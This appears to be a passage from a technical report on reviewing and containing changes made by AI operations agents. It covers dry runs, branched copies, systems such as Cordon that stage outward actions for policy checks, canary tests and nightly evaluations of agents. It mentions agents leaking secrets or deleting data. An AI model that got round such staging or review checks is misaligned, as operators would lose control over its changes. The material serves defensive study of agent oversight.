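### What a dry run can predict

All four kinds of review work better when people can see what a command would do. A dry run calculates and reports the changes a command would make without making them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system that agents at Google may change to offer a dry run.

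In Terraform, the dry run is called a plan. *Terraform* (2022) explains how the tool compares configuration files, which describe the infrastructure someone wants, with its state file of existing infrastructure. The tool then uses the differences to list what to create, update and destroy.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, goes further by sending the trial request to the real server. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in missing settings with their defaults, validates the result, and runs the admission checks, which can reject or modify a request. It then returns the finished object without storing it. The admission checks have to distinguish trial requests from real ones. Otherwise, as Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* explains, a check that deducts each request from the available quota would use some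 of it up on a change that never happens.

Dry runs predict configuration well because the new settings depend only on the request and the existing settings, which are both available beforehand. In Kubernetes, the same code also processes trial and real requests. The prediction can still be wrong if someone changes the system before the real run, or if the records are wrong. When Grigorev's state file was missing, for instance, Terraform planned to create a hundred resources, most of which already existed.

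Problems with load, timing and hidden dependence are harder for a dry run to predict because they arise after the configuration changes. In Kubernetes, other programs respond to a newly stored object by starting containers or redirecting traffic. A dry run stores nothing, so it doesn't trigger these responses. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that draining a cell, which takes it out of the load balancer's rotation, may be low-risk normally but high-risk when regional traffic peaks. A dry run could list the same removal at both times. Their statement that dry runs let people "accurately predict the outcome and blast radius" is therefore too strong. Google's own system also assesses current conditions before an agent acts.

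For change A, a dry run would correctly report that the connection limit will rise from 10 to 20 on 200 servers. It wouldn't show that the database accepts only 3,000 connections. Whether the change causes trouble depends on traffic. At a quiet hour the servers might use eight connections each, or 1,600 in total, which the database can handle. Once they average more than 15, they need more than it can accept. A reviewer who knows the database's limit could work this out from the dry run.

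For change B, it would also correctly report that one unattached volume will disappear. The accounting job needs that volume once a month, but the volume's current settings don't record this dependence. To find it, the reviewer would need an attachment history going back more than a month, or a colleague who remembers the job.

A dry run of change C would show the old and new text of the routing rule, so a reviewer could spot an edit made in the wrong place. Althoubi found that edits which locate text by line number corrupted 99.1 percent of files after the lines had shifted by one. But if the correct rule takes 40 of the 200 servers out of use, the other 160 must each handle 25 percent more traffic, and the diff doesn't show whether they can. It also doesn't show whether the agent's own connection depends on the old rule.

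A dry run would have helped Atlassian only if it had shown what each ID referred to, because a list of 883 IDs would have looked normal. A reviewer would have found it hard to miss 883 lines of "delete entire site".

Dry runs are also limited when an agent improvises, because each one starts from the system's current state. If the fourth command creates a volume and the fifth attaches it, a dry run of the fifth will fail because the volume doesn't exist yet. To preview the whole sequence, the agent needs an environment where it can actually run the fourth command without affecting customers.

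## Rehearsing a one-off change on a copy

A staging environment suits planned releases because a team builds it once and sends every new version through it. It is less useful for an improvised repair, which depends on details of the live system at that moment, such as a full quota or the ID of one volume.

An agent can work on a branch, an isolated copy of a system's state that shares unchanged data with the original. The agent creates the branch when it needs one, so nobody has to foresee the change. Unlike a dry run, a branch lets the agent run a command, see what happened and choose the next command. When it has finished, the agent can merge the branch into the original or discard it.

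### How a branch works

Copying a large database in full is slow and doubles the storage. Branches avoid this by using copy-on-write. At first, a branch holds almost no data of its own, and the agent reads the original data through it. When the agent changes data, the system copies the affected piece and applies the change to the copy. If the agent changes 1 GB of a 500 GB database, the branch needs roughly 1 GB of extra space.

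*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a Linux file system that lets an agent try changes in a separate branch. The first time the agent edits a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's own folder. To find a file, it checks that folder first, then any parent branches, and finally the original folder. It also leaves a marker for each deleted file so the original doesn't reappear. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds in a folder of 100 files and 310 microseconds in one of 10,000. Merging 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

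BranchFS isolates branches from one another, so an agent can try three fixes at the same time. Once one branch merges, the others become invalid. The original stays read-only while any branch exists, which prevents conflicts. This works for a coding agent in its own folder, but not for a shop's live system, which has to keep recording orders while the agent rehearses.

BranchFS also covers only files. If a program on the branch sends a message over the network, discarding the branch doesn't recall it. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call that would isolate running programs as well, but they have not yet built it.

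The merge is a natural point for human review. In *GitLake* (2026), a design for versioning large data stores, agents work freely on branches and a person approves the merge into production. The reviewer can then inspect the complete set of changes, which an improvising agent can't supply in advance. However, some systems can create branches but not merge them, so the agent has to repeat its commands on the original, where they may have different results.

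### Databases and the programs that use them

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of agent work: developing software, reproducing a failure, cleaning data, searching for a plan and running simulations. In each, the agent repeatedly creates a branch, changes it and runs queries to judge the result. None of the six completed every workload within its two-hour limit.

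The two most capable products, Neon and Dolt, had opposite weaknesses. Neon gives every branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast, but its cloud service allowed only 20 active branches. Neon completed 33 of the 1,000 steps in the planning search. Dolt runs all branches on one server and created them about 25 times as fast as Neon, but its reads became up to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. It completed 170 steps.

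These failures matter less for a single repair, which may need only a few branches. In the workload closest to incident response, the agent searches for the transaction that caused an error. It replays half of the transaction log on a branch, checks for the error, and keeps halving the range, so a log of 1,000 transactions needs about ten branches. Five of the six systems completed this workload, and the provider of the sixth had disabled the researchers' access.

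Merging is a bigger obstacle for repairs. Dolt can merge a branch and show how it differs from the original, but Neon can do neither, so an agent using Neon would have to run its repair again on the live database.

*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026), a later system, completes all five workloads. It slows queries by a factor of 1.12 to 1.75 compared with databases without branching. It can also branch several databases and a file system together, then make all their merged changes visible at once. But every query to the data it manages has to pass through Chronos, so a company would need to install it before the incident.

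Branching only a database can introduce a new error. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, give the example of an agent that uses a Python program to inspect a database's structure and then tries out alternatives. If the agent branches the database but not the program, the program keeps outdated information in memory. Suppose the agent renames the column `phone` to `mobile` on a branch and then discards the branch. The program may keep querying the original database for `mobile`, which doesn't exist there, and the agent may blame the repair for the failure.

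The opposite mistake, branching the program but leaving it connected to the original database, is more dangerous because the agent's trial changes go straight into the real data. Files can cause a similar problem. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if only the files are rolled back, a running program still has contents in memory that are no longer on disk.

A correct branch has to include everything the running session depends on, such as open files, memory and database connections. The prototype in *Agentic Data Environments* saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. Outside services remain a problem because their owners would have to offer versioned interfaces, or the agent would have to use recordings or a model of the services' behaviour.

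A cloud account also contains load balancers, quotas and permissions, which none of these tools can branch. For networks, engineers can use a digital twin, a model they update to match the real network. In *Aether* (2026), agents use one to assess a proposed change, plan tests and run them. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, warns that a twin can drift from the real network and make wrong predictions.

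### Holding back outward actions

Discarding a branch can't recall an email or restore a volume that a cloud provider has deleted. Data-processing engineers have long known a version of this as the output commit problem. As *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) explains, a system can return to an earlier state after a failure but can't retract output it has already sent.

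*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with staged effects, which are outward actions that the system holds back until it has checked the whole task. It treats the task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The system intercepts each tool request after the agent has filled in the details but before the tool acts.

In their main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message could leak the key.

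Cordon handles the task in three phases. In the prepare phase, it applies any file edits and deletions the agent makes to shadow state, a private view of the workspace. The agent sees its own edits there, but the real files don't change. Cordon puts the Slack message in an outbox with a record of its destination, its contents and the results it came from. Cordon also records how each result led to the next, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the log.

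During the validate phase, Cordon checks the edits, the outbox and these links together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. A message based on a secret can fail this check even if it no longer contains the secret's exact text.

Cordon then commits or aborts. If it commits, it moves the approved edits into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If it aborts, it discards the edits, blocks the messages and keeps a record for auditors. The paper gives the condition for committing as a formula:

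`commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)`

T is the transaction, C_t is the intent, authority and policy in force at time t, E is the set of outward actions, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the transaction passes validation, every outward action is still in the outbox, and the local changes can still be undone.

This protection ends when a message leaves the outbox. Cordon records each release so that it doesn't send the same message twice after a crash. If it can't determine whether a message went out, it leaves that message for someone to review.

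### What Cordon's results cover

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which they built by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

The advantage is probably smaller in practice. Each workflow appears to have faced only one kind of defence, so a company that combines several might stop more than 14. The researchers also designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so a perfect score is weak evidence about risks that no rule covers. Cordon doesn't seem to have succeeded by blocking everything, though. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent scored 90 and 100 percent with Cordon, and 87.5 and 100 percent with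 no protection.

The risky workflows came from coding, incident response, document processing, office work, customer support and data analysis. The harmful actions included changing sensitive files, leaking secrets and deleting many files at once. In one case, a cleanup command stayed inside a permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon counted the staged deletions and aborted. A similar limit could have stopped Atlassian's script, which deleted 883 sites, but it wouldn't stop change B, which deletes a single volume.

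Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back, measured over 15 trials of five scripted failures. Rolling back meant discarding file changes that had never reached the real workspace. Running the failed step, rolling it back and checking that the task could resume took a median of 179 milliseconds. The same process took about 100 milliseconds with ordinary restore or reset commands in Git, a version-control tool, but these left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task could not resume in any trial.

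None of this was close to a test on cloud infrastructure. Cordon's shadow state covers only files and supported settings that it can control locally. It would have to treat a request to a cloud provider as an outward action, which it can hold back but can't rehearse. Even in the outage example, the agent only writes a note and a message. Most of Cordon's evidence comes from other fields. Bilal and colleagues keep such evidence separate in their survey of operations agents, so that readers don't mistake a borrowed safeguard for one tested on agents that can change live systems.

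### When the agent needs a real answer

Holding back an action works well if the agent can continue without the real reply. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip and then emails a confirmation. Atomix holds the email and gives the agent an artificial "queued" reply. It books the hotel and flight immediately because it can cancel them later, and the agent receives the real replies.

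In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, Atomix never sent it. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, Atomix sent it in 300 of 500 trials. The method therefore depends on someone correctly identifying which actions can't be undone.

No label can solve the problem if an action is irreversible and the agent needs the real reply to choose its next step. Suppose the agent asks a payment provider to replace an access key. The provider permanently cancels the old key and returns a new one, which the agent needs for its next command. If the system holds the request back, the agent gets no new key. The system could invent one, but the provider would reject it in every later test.

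Recorded replies don't help much either. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) notes that they become invalid once an agent takes a path that isn't in the recording, and an improvising agent may do so at any step.

The remaining option is to rehearse in stretches. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a system that runs agents' likely next actions ahead of time, treats any call whose effects it can't capture as a barrier and makes that call only when its turn comes. Similarly, a repair tool could rehearse up to such a call, make it for real and then start a new rehearsal. A ten-command repair with two such calls in the middle would have three rehearsed stretches, and the agent would have to make the first permanent before knowing whether the third will work.

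Even a fully staged task can fail at release. If the outbox holds irreversible requests to two services, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that Atomix can't prevent this unless the services support a joint commit. It retries the failed request and, if that doesn't work, reports to the operator which actions went through.

### A copy without customers

A branch copies the shop's data but not its customer traffic. BranchBench left out other users to study a single agent's work. Change A would look harmless on such a branch because nobody would be competing for the database's connections. The team could replay recorded customer requests, but each replayed checkout might charge a card again. Simulating the payment provider would prevent that, but the rehearsal would then depend on made-up replies.

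The original keeps changing during the rehearsal. If the shop receives 20 orders a minute and a rehearsal takes 15 minutes, the branch will be missing 300 orders by the end. *Git4Data* (2026) warns that replacing a live table with its branch would silently discard such changes.

A safer merge compares the agent's version and the live version with the data as it was at the moment of branching. If only one version of a record has changed, the merge keeps that one. If both have changed in different ways, a person, a policy or an agent has to resolve the conflict.

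This comparison can miss conflicts between separate records. Suppose the agent finds an idle server and assigns checkout work to it on a branch. Meanwhile, an engineer assigns the same server to the search service by editing a different record. The edits merge without a conflict, but together they overload the server. Atomix can catch some of these cases because it also records what the agent read and aborts if another task it manages has since changed that information.

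The agent can then start again from a newer copy. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database for agents, lets a branch move its starting point to the latest data, but the agent would still need to repeat its tests. On a busy system, the agent could have to do this often. If relevant changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, a five-minute rehearsal has a 39 percent chance of being out of date when it ends (1 − e^(−0.5)). For a one-minute rehearsal, the chance is about 10 percent.

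### Deleting the volume on a copy

To rehearse change B, the agent needs a copy of the cloud account that includes the volume. It may be unable to make the copy in the same account because the storage quota is already full. In a second account with free space, it wouldn't get the quota error that led it to delete the volume, so the team would have to reproduce the quota as well as the data.

On a faithful copy, the deletion succeeds, the new log volume appears and the shop keeps working. The agent could easily conclude that the deletion is safe, even though the monthly accounting job hasn't run yet.

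But on a copy, the agent can also start every scheduled job right after the deletion, and the accounting job would probably fail within minutes instead of at the end of the month. This is the best reason to rehearse change B. Running the jobs early works only if the copy includes the accounting job's schedule and the system holds back anything the job would send out, such as invoices.

Holding back the deletion on the live system is less useful than rehearsing it on a copy. The agent's next step is to create a log volume, and the provider will reject that request until the old volume is gone. The system could hold back both requests and give the agent a made-up ID for the new volume. That would give a reviewer time to question the plan, but it wouldn't show the reviewer or the agent whether anyone needs the old volume.

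### Rerouting customers on a copy

Change C is easier to rehearse. The team could build a copy with the routing rule and 20 servers instead of 200, then send test requests through it. The tests would show whether the rule is badly written or sends requests to the wrong servers. If the copy included the agent's own connection, the agent could also check whether the rule would lock it out.

Capacity is harder to test because the team can create artificial traffic on the copy but has to estimate how busy the real servers will be when the change takes effect. If the rule takes 40 servers out of use, the other 160 have to take over their traffic. If they were running at 70 percent of capacity, they would rise to 87.5 percent, which they could probably manage. If they were already at 85 percent, the load would be about 106 percent of their capacity.

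The original can also change in ways a merge won't detect. Suppose the faulty servers recover during the rehearsal and a different group starts to fail. Nobody has edited the live rule, so the merge finds no conflict, and the agent takes healthy servers out of use. The agent should therefore check the servers again immediately before applying the rule.

The agent can run all these checks before it applies the edit, but it can't tell whether payments recover until real customers' requests follow the new rule.

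## Canary tests and changes that happen only once

A canary test applies a change to a small part of a system first, so engineers can see how it handles real customers' requests while limiting the risk. But an improvised repair often has only one target, which leaves nowhere to try it first. Even a repair that applies to many targets can pass its canary test and then bring down the service.

### A canary as an experiment

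Much like a medical trial, a canary test has a treated group (the canary), an untreated group (the control), one or more measurements, and a rule for deciding what to do with the result. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe canaries at Netflix that give the new version to randomly chosen users. Because the two groups differ only by chance and in the software they use, engineers can attribute a large enough difference in the measurements to the software.

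Engineers have to measure the canary and control groups separately. Google points out that the 1 percent error rate in the earlier example of a faulty release may look like ordinary noise on a chart of the whole service. Splitting the same data by version shows one failure in five on the canary and hardly any on the control. Google also recommends judging a canary by a few measurements that reflect what users notice, such as failed requests and response times. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming anyone, and engineers soon ignore a canary that keeps raising false alarms.

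The number of requests a canary needs depends on how small a fault it has to find. Suppose the old version fails 0.1 percent of requests and a bad change would raise that to 1 percent. The team accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the fault. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of requests for each group:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

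Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the chance of detection. With rates of 0.01 and 0.001, n is about 1,055 requests per group, which should produce ten or eleven errors in the canary and about one in the control. Detecting a fault that breaks 20 percent of requests takes only about 30 requests per group, but detecting one that raises the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 23,500.

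A busy service can collect 1,055 requests in seconds. The shop receives 20 orders a minute across 200 servers, so a canary on one server would need more than seven days to collect that many, and a canary on ten servers would need almost 18 hours. Smaller samples reliably catch only severe faults. A function that fails 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 calls, the minimum in the AWS example, without an error.

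Repairs are easier to test this way because they should produce a large improvement. If one payment in ten is failing and a repair would bring that down to 0.1 percent, about 73 orders per group are enough to detect the difference. Ten servers would collect them in 73 minutes, which is still a long time to leave payments failing.

The formula also assumes that the team tests the result only once. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers repeated the test during a canary, hoping to spot faults early. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing ten times, at evenly spaced points as the sample grows, raises the risk of at least one false alarm from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

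Netflix's solution is a sequential test, which keeps the risk of a false alarm fixed no matter how often someone checks the results. It estimates the full distribution of a measurement in each group, such as how long videos take to start, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. The test flags a difference when the two margins stop overlapping at any point. This can reveal that a few users with slow connections are waiting much longer, even if the average hasn't changed.

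A sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but it has a wider margin than an ordinary test. For n observations and an accepted risk α, the ordinary margin is √(ln(2/α) / 2n), and the sequential margin is 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n). At 1,000 observations and a 5 percent risk, the sequential margin is 8.7 percentage points instead of 4.3, so the sequential test needs about four times as many observations for the same precision.

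In one Netflix canary, the sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from starting. The company's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. These times depend on Netflix's heavy traffic, and the test takes longer for devices that few people use.

An agent testing a repair should also require the canary to do better than the control. In the slow-start example, Netflix tested only whether the new version was worse than the old one. A restart that does nothing for failing payments would pass that test, because it doesn't make them worse.

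### What a canary needs

For this experiment to work, a change needs:

- many similar units, such as servers or users
- harm that shows quickly
- harm that stays within the treated units
- an effect that engineers can withdraw.

The two groups of servers in a canary test should be similar because servers can differ for reasons unrelated to the change, such as an overloaded network. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests changes to its recommendation system before release. Meta matches the two groups on factors such as processor, operating system and region, and sends both the same recorded requests.

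An improvising agent also has to make the same change on later servers as it made on the canary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent on trial must not modify itself during its canary, because the team would then be monitoring something it hadn't approved. The same reasoning applies to commands. Suppose an agent raises a limit on one server, reads the logs, and adds a restart on the next. The first server's health is then weak evidence that the second will be healthy. Once a repair has worked on the canary, the agent should turn it into a fixed script before repeating it.

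A canary can catch harm only if the harm appears before the canary ends. Google's worldwide outage on 12 June 2025 was an extreme case. Engineers had released new code region by region, but nothing during that rollout used the faulty part, according to the company's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). A later policy change with blank fields triggered the faulty code. Google's systems copied the policy data worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed in every region.

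Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to finish a single job, such as encoding a video. For a storage volume that an accounting job uses once a month, that would mean waiting at least a month.

Google's 1 percent figure also depends on harm being proportional to the canary's share of traffic, which isn't true of every fault. Nadgowda and colleagues describe a change under test that sent badly formed data to a shared prediction service at Meta. The machines that received it couldn't serve anyone until they restarted. A similar service might have 500 machines and receive 1,000 requests a second, 5 percent of them from a canary. If each canary request disabled one working machine, 50 would fail every second and all 500 would be down in ten seconds.

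Where it can, Meta sends test requests to separate copies of the services they depend on. Over 90 days, programs on the copies of one ranking service crashed or exited abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the machines that served users. The copies used less than 1 percent of the service's capacity. The prediction service runs on scarce, specialized hardware, so Meta confines test requests to one group of its machines and monitors the service for trouble. The monitors typically took one or two minutes to stop an experiment after first detecting a problem. That would be too slow for the ten-second failure, so the confinement has to limit the damage.

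Rolling back a change may not undo its effects. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that splitting traffic may be enough as a canary test for an agent that only reads and summarizes, but that agents with more consequential tools also need ways to compensate for their actions. If a canary sends wrong invoices to 5 percent of customers, the other 95 percent are safe, but rolling it back does not recall the invoices already sent.

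### Changes A, B and C

None of the shop's three changes meets all four requirements.

| What a canary needs | Change A: raise the connection limits | Change B: delete a volume | Change C: edit the routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | Yes, 200 servers | No, one volume | No, one rule for all requests |
| Harm that shows quickly | Only under heavy traffic | No, perhaps not for a month | Usually |
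| Harm that stays within the canary | No, the servers share a database | No, the accounting job fails | No, the rule affects every customer |
| An effect engineers can withdraw | Yes | Only with a backup | Yes, unless the rule locks them out |

Change B can't have a canary. The team could block access to the volume for five weeks before deleting it, so that the accounting job fails while the data still exist. That would be a sensible precaution, but it would test a reversible change rather than the deletion itself and would still have no control group.

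Change C has only one target because of how the shop applies the rule. If the router could apply the rule's new text to 1 percent of requests, each request would become a unit and the other 99 percent would be the control. This canary would quickly expose a rule that sends customers to the wrong servers.

The canary would be much worse at exposing overload. If the new rule takes 40 of the 200 servers out of use, the load on the other 160 rises by 0.25 percent during the canary and by 25 percent once the rule applies to everyone.

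Change A has the same problem, even though its 200 identical servers make it look ideal for a canary test. In a larger version of the change, the agent raises each server's limit from 20 connections to 50, and the database accepts up to 5,000. Before the change, the servers hold a maximum of 4,000 connections in total. After the agent changes ten servers, that maximum rises to 4,300.

The ten changed servers look healthy. They probably do better than the other 190, because their requests no longer wait for a free connection, so the change passes even the stricter test for repairs. But with 33 servers changed, the total reaches 4,990 connections, and changing a 34th takes it past the database's limit of 5,000. Changing all 200 would bring the total to 10,000.

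Widening a rollout gradually catches problems that the first canary misses. If the agent goes from ten servers to 20 and then 40, the total number of connections the fleet requests rises to 4,600 and then 5,200. At 40 servers, the database refuses about 4 percent of them. If the agent had gone straight from ten servers to 200, the database would have refused half.

Even then, comparing the canary with the control could mislead the agent, because the database may refuse connections from unchanged servers too. Google therefore recommends absolute measures as well, such as a target error rate for the whole service. In this case, the most useful measure would be the number of database connections, which rises by 30 for each changed server. After changing the first ten servers, the agent could calculate that the full change needs 10,000 connections. But it would have to think of checking the database,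 and if it did, it could have done the calculation before changing anything.

The canary also has to run at a busy time because this fault, like the one in the smaller version of change A, does not appear when traffic is light.

### Comparing before and after

When a change has only one target, an agent can still compare the system before and after. Google's AI Operator does this when it applies a remedy and waits to see whether the alert clears.

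Counting more requests reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of whatever else changed in the meantime. Suppose 2 percent of payments fail before change C and 1 percent after it, with a million requests counted each time. The margin of error is about 0.03 percentage points, so the failure rate almost certainly fell. But the two million requests give the agent only one observation of what happens when it edits the rule, and the payment company may have fixed a fault of its own at the same time.

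In a canary, the payment company's recovery would help both groups equally. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses this property in a test for canaries whose error rate varies over time. If two equal groups run the same software side by side, each new error is equally likely to come from either group, even when the overall error rate changes.

Before-and-after comparisons tend to make an agent that repairs incidents look more effective than it is, because it acts when things are going badly. Suppose 30 percent of incidents clear up within ten minutes whatever anyone does. An agent whose remedies never work would still see the alert clear within ten minutes 30 percent of the time. If it records those cases as successes, it may reuse the remedies that didn't work.

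The comparison can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Google warns against measurements that cover a longer period than the canary does. If payments have failed at a rate of 10 percent for an hour and the agent fixes the fault completely, ten minutes later the error rate over the past hour will still be 8.3 percent. An agent that reads this figure may conclude that the repair failed and start changing something else.

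Exposing everyone at once produces a result sooner. The whole shop would collect 1,055 orders in 53 minutes, while ten servers would take almost 18 hours. But a bad change does more harm while the team reverses it. If reversing it takes five minutes, 100 orders pass through the faulty version instead of 5.

Some effects are large and immediate enough that a control adds little. In Microsoft's example, memory use more than halved after a restart, and it's hard to think of another explanation. For a less obvious effect, the agent could restore the old routing rule and then apply the new one again. If the errors come back and then disappear a second time, coincidence is unlikely. But this test causes another round of failed payments, and the agent can't run it for change B.

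### Two changes that reached everyone at once

Canary tests can also miss changes made by people. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other companies' websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), it began with a permissions change that engineers were gradually rolling out across a group of database servers.

Every five minutes, a query on that group produced a file that Cloudflare's network uses to recognize bots. On servers with the new permissions, the query returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. The files with duplicate entries exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

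Cloudflare sent these files to its whole network as quickly as possible because attackers change their methods quickly. The gradual rollout therefore limited how many database servers changed, but not how many customers a bad file could reach. If engineers had changed 10 percent of the database servers, an effective canary would have exposed about 10 percent of the traffic to the problem. Under Cloudflare's setup, each new file would have had about a 10 percent chance of being bad, and any bad file would have gone to the whole network.

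The network kept recovering and failing as good and bad files alternated, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Every machine received the same file, so they had no unchanged group for comparison. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. By 13:37 the engineers were confident the file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they sent out a correct one.

A second outage, on 5 December, came from a change that engineers hadn't planned when they started. According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers were gradually raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for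 about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

The improvised change lacked the gradual rollout that the planned one had. An agent could easily skip a gradual rollout too, since changes B and C both come up while it is trying to get payments working, and the quickest tool available may be global.

In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses bad ones automatically. Teams can use it for anything from a data file to a single switch. Cloudflare's software now keeps using its old file if it can't read a new one. The company expects that the November change would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. A similar system could give change C the canary test it lacks, provided the agent has no faster way to edit the rule.

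### Rollouts that adapt

Canaries take time, and AI is increasing the number of changes that need one. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's measurements. A team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each canary. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that organizations aim to increase productivity up to fourfold with AI coding tools. If releases also rose fourfold, to 80 a day, each canary could last at most 18 minutes.

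The paper predicts that standard canaries and the waiting periods in a rollout will become bottlenecks. It proposes replacing them with "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", in which sensitive automated checks evaluate the live system's health at machine speed. It proposes the same checks for systems that produce data, to catch errors before other programs use the data. Cloudflare needed such a check in November. The paper says Google must invest in this approach, but gives no detailed design or results.

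Parts of the idea already exist. Netflix's sequential tests can end a canary as soon as the evidence is clear. On Workers, its service for running customers' code, Cloudflare varies the pace by customer, starting with free-plan users and updating the most critical groups more slowly. In one week it started more than 50 of these rollouts, many overlapping. Nadgowda and colleagues write that decisions about whether a release should go further increasingly draw on models trained to estimate risk.

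Faster checks don't increase the number of customers, though. In 18 minutes, a canary on ten of the shop's servers would receive 18 orders. If the change makes 1 percent of orders fail, there is an 83 percent chance that all 18 succeed. Some harm also takes a fixed time to appear. A memory leak might take six hours to fill a server, however quickly the software analyses the measurements.

Adaptive rollouts should therefore help most where canaries already work well, on busy services with many similar servers. They could also make canaries practical for improvised changes like change A, if the checks include the shared database. Change B is a deletion that happens only once, so it has no rollout to adapt. But the agent that chose it handles many incidents, so a team can at least try a new version of the agent on a few incidents first.

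## Testing the agent instead of each change

An improvising agent handles many incidents, so a team can build up a track record for the agent instead of for each change. The team freezes one version of the agent, runs it on many incidents, and uses the results to decide what work to give it.

A version of an agent includes everything that affects which commands it chooses. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists the model, its instructions, its stored memory, its tools, the logic that coordinates them and the rules that constrain it. The parts around the model can matter a lot. In *SREGym*, two agents that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 61 and 76 percent of faults during unrelated disturbances. Changing any of these parts creates a new version with no track record.

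### From past incidents to real ones

A team can give a new version of an agent more responsibility in stages. First, the team replays past incidents and checks what the agent would have done. Then it lets the agent investigate real incidents without write access, and engineers compare its proposals with their own repairs. The team then runs a canary test, in which the new version handles a small share of real incidents and the old version handles the rest. If the new version does well, the team promotes it.

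*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for customer support agents at the Latin American bank Nubank. Each candidate version first handles real or simulated conversations offline, and language models score the results. If a candidate matches or beats the current version, Nubank then tries it on live customers. The share of card delivery requests resolved without human help was 29 percentage points higher with the new agent than with earlier versions. Offline scores also correlated strongly with live results, which suggests that the offline tests were worth running.

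Infrastructure teams have far fewer cases. By the formula for canary tests, a team needs about 353 incidents per version to distinguish a version that repairs 70 percent of incidents from one that repairs 60 percent. A team with 20 incidents a month would need almost three years, even if it split them evenly between the two versions.

A read-only trial also misses part of the repair, because it ends at the first change and the agent never sees what that change would have done. In tests without background disturbances, the agent Stratus averaged 1.88 repair attempts when it had diagnosed the fault correctly and 3.82 when it hadn't. A read-only trial would therefore miss most of the repair when the agent had misdiagnosed the fault.

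### Google's nightly evaluations and autonomy levels

Google tests its operations agents every night on recent incidents, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. To score an agent, it first needs to know the right response to each incident. A program reconstructs what the engineers did from chat messages, incident notes and the commands they typed. Google then grades the resulting reference data by how far it can be trusted:

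- **Bronze** data comes from automatic labelling by rules of thumb.
- **Silver** data also comes from programs, but Google calibrates it against gold data and requires a minimum quality.
- **Gold** data has been verified by human experts.

These grades matter because errors in the reference data distort the score. If 10 percent of the bronze labels were wrong, a perfect agent would score only 90 percent, and an agent that copied the labelling errors would score 100 percent. Google collects gold data as part of normal work. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests a description of the fix, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects. Google also selects a varied sample of incidents for manual review.

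During the nightly run, a language model grades the agent's reasoning and choice of tools, and fixed rules grade its final action. The action has to match the gold data exactly, including which program to roll back and to which version, so a vague suggestion to "rollback" counts as wrong. An agent that finds a different but equally good repair may also fail. Nor can the match reveal the side effects of an action that nobody took during the real incident.

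Testing an agent on recent incidents makes it less likely that the agent has already seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that a fixed set of coding tasks the company released in August 2024 no longer measured progress well, partly because the tasks had leaked into training data. But when the incidents change, an agent may score higher only because that week's incidents were easier, so a team should run the old and new versions on the same incidents.

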